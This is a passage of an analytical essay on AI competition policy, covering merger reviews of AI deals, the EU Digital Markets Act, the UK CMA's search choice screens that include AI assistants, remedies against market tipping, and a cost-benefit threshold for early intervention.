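Italy used its call-in power when Nvidia bought Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software divides work among AI chips. The Commission approved the purchase in December 2024, but Nvidia went to court to argue that the Commission had no right to review it. The ruling, due on 16 December 2026, could determine whether the Commission can use national call-in powers to review purchases of other small AI companies.

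### Stakes in AI developers and hired teams

Cloud companies have gained influence over AI developers without buying them outright. Microsoft invested in OpenAI, while Amazon and Google invested in Anthropic. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority examined all three relationships and concluded that it couldn't review any of them as mergers. After 15 months, it found that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not gained control. Anthropic's British sales were too small for Amazon's investment to qualify for review.

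These conclusions were about legal powers, not whether the partnerships were harmless. In a January 2025 study of the partnerships' effects, the US Federal Trade Commission found that the cloud companies had gained rights to share in the developers' revenue and be consulted on decisions. It also found that the developers had to spend much of the investment on their partners' cloud services. The FTC warned that these terms could raise switching costs and give the cloud companies sensitive information, but it didn't decide whether the partnerships were legal.

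Such investments can also keep a market open. The Justice Department asked Judge Mehta to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, then dropped the request in March 2025 because of possible unintended consequences. Anthropic had warned that a forced sale would harm its business. It has since overtaken OpenAI among American businesses, with help from Google's and Amazon's money and computing power. Blocking the investments to prevent concentration might have protected OpenAI's lead.

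A large company can also hire a developer's staff and license its technology. The British authority decided in September 2024 that Microsoft's deal with Inflection AI was a merger, because the team and its know-how were a large part of the business. It approved the deal because Inflection was not a strong competitor. Germany's authority agreed that such a deal could be a merger but found that Inflection did too little business in Germany for the authority to review it.

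In July 2025, just after OpenAI's plan to buy the coding company Windsurf collapsed, Google paid about $2.4 billion to license Windsurf's technology and hire its chief executive and some of its researchers. For a frontier developer, a small team can matter more than the customers or contracts it leaves behind, so a merger review test based on revenue will often miss the most important part of the deal.

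### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, which runs the best-known website for sharing open-weight models, for $12.93 billion. Hugging Face has annual revenue of only about $150 million, according to Bologa (2026) in *AI Antitrust*. The price is about 86 times that revenue, which is below the EU's usual threshold for merger review.

The US Justice Department is asking whether the purchase could close off an important channel for distributing AI models or tie developers to Nvidia's chips. Many developers already write for CUDA, Nvidia's software, which runs only on its chips. If Hugging Face made models easier to run on CUDA than on competing systems, developers would have another reason to choose Nvidia.

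Nvidia has promised to keep the website open and to support other companies' chips and cloud services. It has a commercial reason to keep open-weight models plentiful, because people who download them need chips to run them. The purchase could therefore mean more competition for OpenAI and Anthropic to face, but less for Nvidia. Ten civil society organisations have asked European authorities to investigate, warning that Europe could come to depend on Nvidia's chips instead of a few companies' models.

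A promise to stay neutral is easier to enforce if an authority makes it a condition of approving the deal. In Europe, that requires a country with the power to review the purchase or refer it to the Commission. Germany might have that power under its purchase-price test if Hugging Face does enough business there. The Run:ai ruling will help clarify whether Italy could refer the purchase too.

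## Special rules and the risk of acting too early or too late

Merger review helps only when one company buys another, but a market can also tip because a firm keeps growing on its own. EU law on abuse of dominance gives the European Commission little to act on until that firm is dominant. Germany, the EU and Britain have each passed rules that can apply to some firms earlier or more easily.

The law thesis *Preventing Tipping in Digital Markets* (Rosshagen, 2024) suggested changing the existing law instead, so that Article 102 would apply once a firm had a dangerous probability of becoming dominant, as American law on attempted monopolization does. Rosshagen rejected a looser American approach based mainly on intent and conduct because it could discourage fair competition. But even under the stricter test, an authority would have to define the market and show where it was heading, which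 is usually the hardest part.

### Rules with an earlier trigger

Section 20(3a) of Germany's competition act, in force since 2021, comes closest to a ban on making a market tip. It applies to firms with "superior market power" over smaller competitors, a lower bar than dominance, in markets with network effects or several groups of users. Such a firm breaks the law if it hinders rivals from gaining their own network effects and thereby creates a serious risk to competition on the merits. An AI developer might do this by paying travel sites not to connect to other assistants.

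Published uses of the rule seem rare, and none appears to involve an AI developer. Because the rule is about indirect network effects, it fits an assistant that connects users with shops and advertisers, but it may not fit a developer whose lead comes from computing power or faster research.

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) imposes standing duties on "gatekeepers", which are firms whose services many businesses need to reach their customers. Normally, a firm qualifies only if its position is already entrenched and durable. Under Article 17(4), the Commission can also designate a firm that will foreseeably gain such a position in the near future. That firm has only some of the usual duties, such as letting users take their data elsewhere, and only as far as needed to stop it from entrenching itself unfairly. The Commission doesn't have to prove any abuse.

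However, the DMA covers only listed types of service, which include search engines, browsers and virtual assistants but not AI models. ICLE points out that a standalone assistant may therefore fall outside the act however large it grows, unless the Commission stretches one of the existing categories. The Commission doesn't appear to have designated any standalone AI assistant or model service, or to have used Article 17(4) at all.

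The act covers AI features inside a service that the Commission has already designated. In early 2026 the Commission opened a proceeding to specify how Google must give other companies' AI services the same access to Android's features that its own AI services have. It has also been investigating cloud computing and reviewing whether the act deals adequately with AI. In July the Autorité de la concurrence urged it to consider extending the act to the marketplaces through which cloud companies distribute AI models. If the Commission did so, the Autorité thinks developers should have guaranteed access to these marketplaces and fair visibility on them.

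Britain's *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* lets the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) give a firm "strategic market status" in a particular digital activity. The firm must have a large turnover, substantial and entrenched market power, and a position of strategic significance. The CMA must look at least five years ahead when it assesses market power, and consider what would happen if it did not designate the firm. Once it designates a firm, the CMA can write rules for that firm alone.

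The CMA used this power on Google's search business in October 2025. According to the CMA's *Strategic market status investigation into Google's general search services* (2025), Google handled more than 90 percent of British searches, and no traditional rival had grown significantly relative to it for at least 15 years. ChatGPT received between one and two billion British queries in June 2025, but people still used AI assistants much less than Google for the kind of question they would ask a search engine. The CMA expected Google's power to last, partly because Google could build AI into its own search results.

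The CMA left Google's Gemini assistant out of the designation. Some people used Gemini much like a search engine, but the evidence was mixed, and the CMA called the assistant sector small, new and highly dynamic. The CMA therefore used its five-year view mainly to judge whether Google's existing power would last. An authority worried about a firm with little power today would find such a view harder to use.

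### AI assistants on Google's choice screens

The most advanced plan to open a distribution channel to AI assistants comes from the same British case. A choice screen asks people which search service they want as their default. The CMA (2025) suggested including AI assistants on the screen in June 2025, before it designated Google. In January 2026 the CMA proposed to legally require choice screens on Android phones and to add them to the Chrome browser. According to the CMA's *Proposed User Choice CR roundtable summary*, adding the screen to Chrome on desktop computers and Apple's mobile devices would reach another 15 to 35 million people.

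OpenAI (2026) called the January package a positive step but asked for more precision. On 23 September the CMA (2026) published a new version that includes AI assistants if they meet technical, security and other requirements. The CMA's chief executive, Sarah Cardell, said people were increasingly using assistants as their search service, although Google's choice screens didn't include them.

People would see the choice screen when they set up an Android phone or first open Chrome, and again every year. They couldn't skip it the first time. *Google faces 12-slot UK search choice screen open to AI assistants* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the plan also includes a "test-drive" of at least a week. This trial could lead some people to switch. Some of the Google users whom Allcott and colleagues paid to try Bing kept using it afterwards, although they had twice as long to get used to it.

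The screen has 12 places. If more than 12 services qualify, the five most popular get places and the other seven places go to services picked at random, according to EconoTimes' *Google Challenges UK Plan to Include AI Assistants on Search Choice Screens* (2026). With 19 qualifying services, for example, the 14 outside the top five would each have a 50% chance of appearing. Users could open a longer list, though many probably wouldn't.

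The CMA published about 30 responses on 26 October. Google argued that AI assistants fall outside the activity for which the CMA had designated it, and that the assistants could push rival search engines off the screen and send less traffic to publishers. The legal argument has some force because the CMA had left Gemini out of the designation. But a service can be a useful alternative to Google Search without needing regulation of its own.

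OpenAI supported including assistants but objected to Google deciding which of its potential competitors qualify. Under the draft, Google would assess applicants every six months and report its decisions to the CMA. A new assistant that Google wrongly rejected might wait half a year for another chance, while its rivals could release several new models. OpenAI asked for clearer rules and prompt oversight.

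DuckDuckGo, a small search engine, objected to how the CMA would measure popularity. For the first six months, the CMA would count downloads from Google's app store, even though people download AI apps for many purposes besides search. DuckDuckGo said its selection rate in France tripled once it reached the top five. If ChatGPT and a few other assistants took the top five places in Britain, a search engine that now relies on one of those places would depend on being given a random one.

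Whether choice screens work is also in doubt. The Knight-Georgetown Institute (KGI, 2026) told the CMA that choice screens alone had failed to change market conditions in Europe. ICLE likewise found that their past effects were modest and short-lived, and added that repeated prompts waste the time of millions of people who already know what they want. ICLE treats this record as a reason to do less, whereas KGI objects to relying on choice screens alone.

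A successful screen would make search more competitive, but it might also make the market for assistants more concentrated. ChatGPT already has about two-thirds of British web visits to the main chatbots, so it would probably win many of the people who leave Google.

Wraight (2026) reported on 5 November that the CMA was still analysing responses on the Google search user choice rule and expected to decide by the end of the year.

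### Which remedy fits which loop

A remedy can slow tipping only if it addresses the advantage that sustains the lead. Choice screens, for example, address defaults and habit, but they don't help a user who wants to switch providers and can't take a year of stored conversations with them.

Portability, which lets customers take their data to a new supplier, reduces that switching cost. In the earlier example, suppliers with costs of $100 a year sold at $70 in the first year and $130 in the second, because switching cost $30. If portability cuts the switching cost to $10, the prices become $90 and $110, and the customer still pays $200 in total. Portability helps when a better rival with costs of $80 arrives in the second year. The rival can win the customer at just under $90 and make a profit, which it couldn't do when switching cost $30.

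The customer therefore gives up a bargain now for a better chance to leave later. Portability can also expose private information, since a careless newcomer could leak what an assistant remembers about a user's illnesses or a friend's divorce. Rules also differ in what they make portable. In June 2026 the CMA required Google to let people send their search data to authorised companies. SCL's *CMA announces further action on Google search services in UK* (2026) gives rewards platforms and sellers of personalised offers as examples, but neither competes with Google in search.

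Interoperability, which lets products from different companies work together, helps people who want to use two assistants or replace one part of a system. The Autorité wants outside agents to work with the large companies' existing services on reasonable technical and contractual terms. This creates a security risk, because an agent that can read messages and make payments can do a lot of damage if someone takes control of it. A mandatory standard can also remain in force after the technology it was written for is obsolete. Forced openness can raise early prices too, as in Xu and colleagues' model.

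Data sharing acts on the feedback loop from usage to quality, and it helps newcomers much more than an established second firm. Suppose a newcomer has 1 percent as much data as the leader and errors fall slowly as data increases, as in the earlier curve with a = 0.1. The newcomer then makes about 58 percent more errors than the leader. Receiving a tenth of the leader's data reduces that gap to 25 percent. For a rival that already has a quarter of the leader's data, receiving the same amount reduces the gap only from 15 to 11 percent.

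Sharing only a sample of the data can provide much of the benefit while exposing fewer people's records. But conversations with an assistant reveal far more than clicks on search results, and removing names may not hide who wrote them. Hagiu and Wright found that the prospect of data sharing can also discourage firms from offering early discounts.

Giving rivals access to computing power can offset the leader's advantage of scale, but it is expensive. In the earlier example, a leader and a rival each spent $5 billion on training, and the rival sold a quarter as much. To give both the same training cost per unit, a government would have to pay $3.75 billion of the rival's bill. If the market grew tenfold and the leader responded with a $50 billion training run, the subsidy for a rival that matched it would have to rise to $37.5 billion. The government would also have to decide which rivals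 deserve the subsidy.

An authority could instead limit how much scarce capacity the leaders reserve. But cloud companies and chipmakers rely on long commitments when they decide what to build, so a limit could leave everyone with less computing power. Requiring cloud companies to treat developers equally carries less of that risk, though it doesn't help a developer that can't afford the listed price.

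These remedies do little about AI that speeds up its developer's own research. The direct remedy would be to require a leading developer to rent out its best internal model, but developers sometimes have safety reasons to keep such a model to themselves.

### The French preference for existing law

The Autorité recommended in July that governments fully apply the laws they already have before writing new ones. Where an innovation needs special treatment, the Autorité prefers to start with soft law, such as guidance and voluntary commitments, and thinks any new binding rules should come from the EU. Most of the companies and organisations it consulted also wanted a stable framework. They pointed out that new standards take a long time to develop while the technology changes quickly.

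It recommends that competition authorities watch large technology companies' investments in AI developers and check whether people can in practice use assistants other than the built-in one. It also recommends open processes for writing the standards that shopping agents will use, so that no dominant firm controls them.

Soft measures are quick to introduce and easy to correct, which suits a market this unsettled. But they rely on voluntary cooperation, and the firms whose cooperation matters most have the least reason to give it. Anthropic and Google made it easier to import memories from other assistants when they were trying to take users from ChatGPT. An authority may therefore get voluntary openness from challengers but need binding rules for the leader.

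### What chance of tipping justifies action

*Tipping*, a paper by the economics consultancy Oxera, distinguishes two kinds of mistake. An authority can intervene in a market that was never going to tip, or fail to intervene in one that was. Because it can't tell the two markets apart with certainty, anything it does to make one mistake rarer makes the other more common.

Suppose a needless intervention costs society 1 and a timely one saves 3. If the chance of tipping is p, acting gains 3p on average and loses 1 − p. The gain is larger when p is above 25 percent. More generally, acting pays when

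p > C / (C + B)

where C is the cost of a needless intervention and B is the saving from a timely one.

| Case | Cost if needless (C) | Saving if timely (B) | Acting pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 3 | 25% |
| Needless action costs twice as much | 2 | 3 | 40% |
| Both estimates were too favourable to acting | 2 | 1.5 | 57% |
| Both estimates were too unfavourable | 0.5 | 6 | 8% |
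| Cheap temporary order | 0.2 | 1.5 | 12% |

If C and B could each be off by a factor of two, the threshold could lie anywhere from 8 to 57 percent. Nobody has measured either nearly that well for AI. Two reasonable officials could therefore agree that a market has a 30 percent chance of tipping and still disagree about whether to act.

The threshold depends only on the averages of C and B, so uncertainty about them doesn't automatically favour caution. If C is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2, and B is equally likely to be 1.5 or 6, the averages are 1.25 and 3.75 and the threshold is still 25 percent. But a small chance of a very large loss can move it. If there is one chance in ten that a timely intervention would prevent a loss of 30 rather than 3, the threshold falls to 15 percent. It rises to 39 percent if there is instead one chance in ten that a needless intervention would cause a loss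 of 10 rather than 1.

The calculation so far assumes that the remedy works. Suppose it works only half the time, and a failed intervention costs as much as a needless one. The threshold then doubles to 50 percent. A remedy that works less than a quarter of the time is never worth trying. The hypothetical test in the earlier section, whose alarms were right 40 percent of the time, would justify a reliable remedy but not one that works half the time. Choice screens have a weak record in Europe, so their chance of success may matter more than the chance of tipping.

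An authority can also wait to learn whether the market is tipping. Suppose the chance of tipping is 30 percent and the authority will know for certain in a year. Acting now gains 0.2 on average. Waiting is better even if the delay removes three-quarters of the benefit of intervening, because the authority avoids all needless interventions. If the chance of tipping is 60 percent, acting now gains 1.4 on average, and waiting is better only if the delay removes less than about 22 percent of the benefit.

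A year is rarely enough to tell whether a market has tipped, however. Nobody could be sure whether the market had tipped to MySpace even after several years, and the American case against Google Search took almost five years to reach a remedy. An authority has less reason to wait when it expects to learn little by waiting.

### Those who would act early

Stucke and Ezrachi argue in *Antitrust & AI supply chains* that delay destroys most of the benefit of intervening, and that keeping a market contestable is far easier than making it so again. Many competition officials have told them that their agencies missed or underestimated the forces that made Google, Apple, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft so powerful. Fines came too late or were too small, and cases took years, so the companies kept their positions.

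As evidence that investors don't expect this to change, they note that Meta's shares rose more than 20 percent the day after senators berated its chief executive in early 2024. This is weak evidence because Meta had also just published strong results. The broader record is more persuasive, since all five companies have stayed powerful through a decade of investigations.

But the same article cites a study that counted 209 failed platforms over 20 years, most of which had lasted about five years or less. If most platforms fail without intervention, acting early will often prove unnecessary. Stucke and Ezrachi reasonably use the figures to ask why a few companies survived, but an official dealing with a young platform doesn't yet know whether it will be one of them.

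The Commission has taken a similar view. In July 2024 it joined the British and American authorities in promising to address risks in AI before the harm became irreversible, and it gave a similar reason for its WhatsApp order. That order was temporary, which keeps C low, and it restored terms that Meta had recently chosen to offer.

### Those who would wait

ICLE accepts that acting too late can let a firm entrench itself, but thinks authorities pay too little attention to the risk of acting too early. In its comments to the Autorité, it described the two risks as symmetrical. To regulate AI in advance, officials would have to predict which products will matter and how fast they will develop. If they guess wrong, their rules may stop companies from trying new designs or business models.

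It gives several reasons to expect continued competition, including weak network effects, new developers that keep raising money, and uses of AI so varied that one firm is unlikely to win them all. It also treats investment and the pace of innovation as better signs of competition in a young industry than market shares. The fall in AI stock prices since then shows a drawback of using investment this way, because funding can shrink for reasons unrelated to competition.

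Some of the evidence has changed since early 2026. ICLE cited the fall in ChatGPT's share of chatbot traffic, from about 86 to 65 percent, as a sign of how quickly leadership can change, and wrote that large platforms didn't appear to have a decisive structural advantage. But Google has gained the most from ChatGPT's decline, which is more reassuring for people worried about OpenAI than for those worried about established technology companies.

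ICLE's best argument is that a strict rule against building assistants into existing products could protect OpenAI, which has the most popular assistant, from Google, its strongest challenger. The DMA restricts Google when it builds AI into Android, but may not apply to OpenAI. Judge Mehta gave a similar reason for refusing to ban Google from favouring Gemini in Chrome. Google's competitors all promote their own AI products, and he didn't want to handicap Google alone.

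This is a reason to write rules around conduct instead of a fixed list of companies. Authorities may still have reason to act on built-in assistants. Requiring Android to give ChatGPT the same access as Gemini would add a competitor, while forbidding Google to offer Gemini on Android would remove one.

### Markets that authorities have given up on

At the Harvard Kennedy School seminar, Rose and Sallet asked whether authorities give up too soon on tipped markets and focus instead on stopping dominant firms from spreading into neighbouring ones. Their question complicates the choice between early and late action. In Google's case, an authority that followed this pattern would protect competition in AI assistants but accept that search was lost. Rules that only let authorities protect neighbouring markets could entrench monopolies that competitors might still have beaten.

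Sallet also works for the attorney general of Colorado, one of the states suing Google over search, so he has a professional interest in the answer. But the browser market did reopen to competition, and AI assistants may yet reopen search.

If tipped markets can reopen, late action is worth more than Stucke and Ezrachi suppose, and an authority loses less by waiting for better evidence. But an authority that waits to see whether a market tips would then have to act if it does, rather than decide it is too late.

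### Competition and safety

Rivalry between AI developers may also affect how carefully they release new models. A company that expects a competitor to launch next week has a reason to cut its safety tests short. By that argument, a company with a secure lead could spend longer on testing. But it would also have fewer rivals to expose its mistakes, and customers unhappy with its safety record would have no good alternative.

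Europe's top antitrust enforcer said in September 2026 that competition in AI mitigates risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*, but also raised concerns about the need to regulate AI companies. A senior American official, asked about developers working together on safety, wanted to hear more about such plans before deciding whether they were a problem. The two officials were answering different questions, and a regulator could want both strong rivalry and some cooperation.

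The effects of cooperation between developers depend on what they agree to do. If two developers tell each other about a way to trick their models into helping criminals, both products become safer and customers lose nothing. If the three leading developers agree to hold back their next models for six months, customers can't turn to anyone else in the meantime. The delay might prevent a disaster, but it would also resemble the agreements to limit supply that competition law usually forbids, and the companies might use it to protect their profits. An authority could ask the companies to explain the danger, set an end date and let an independent body check the tests.
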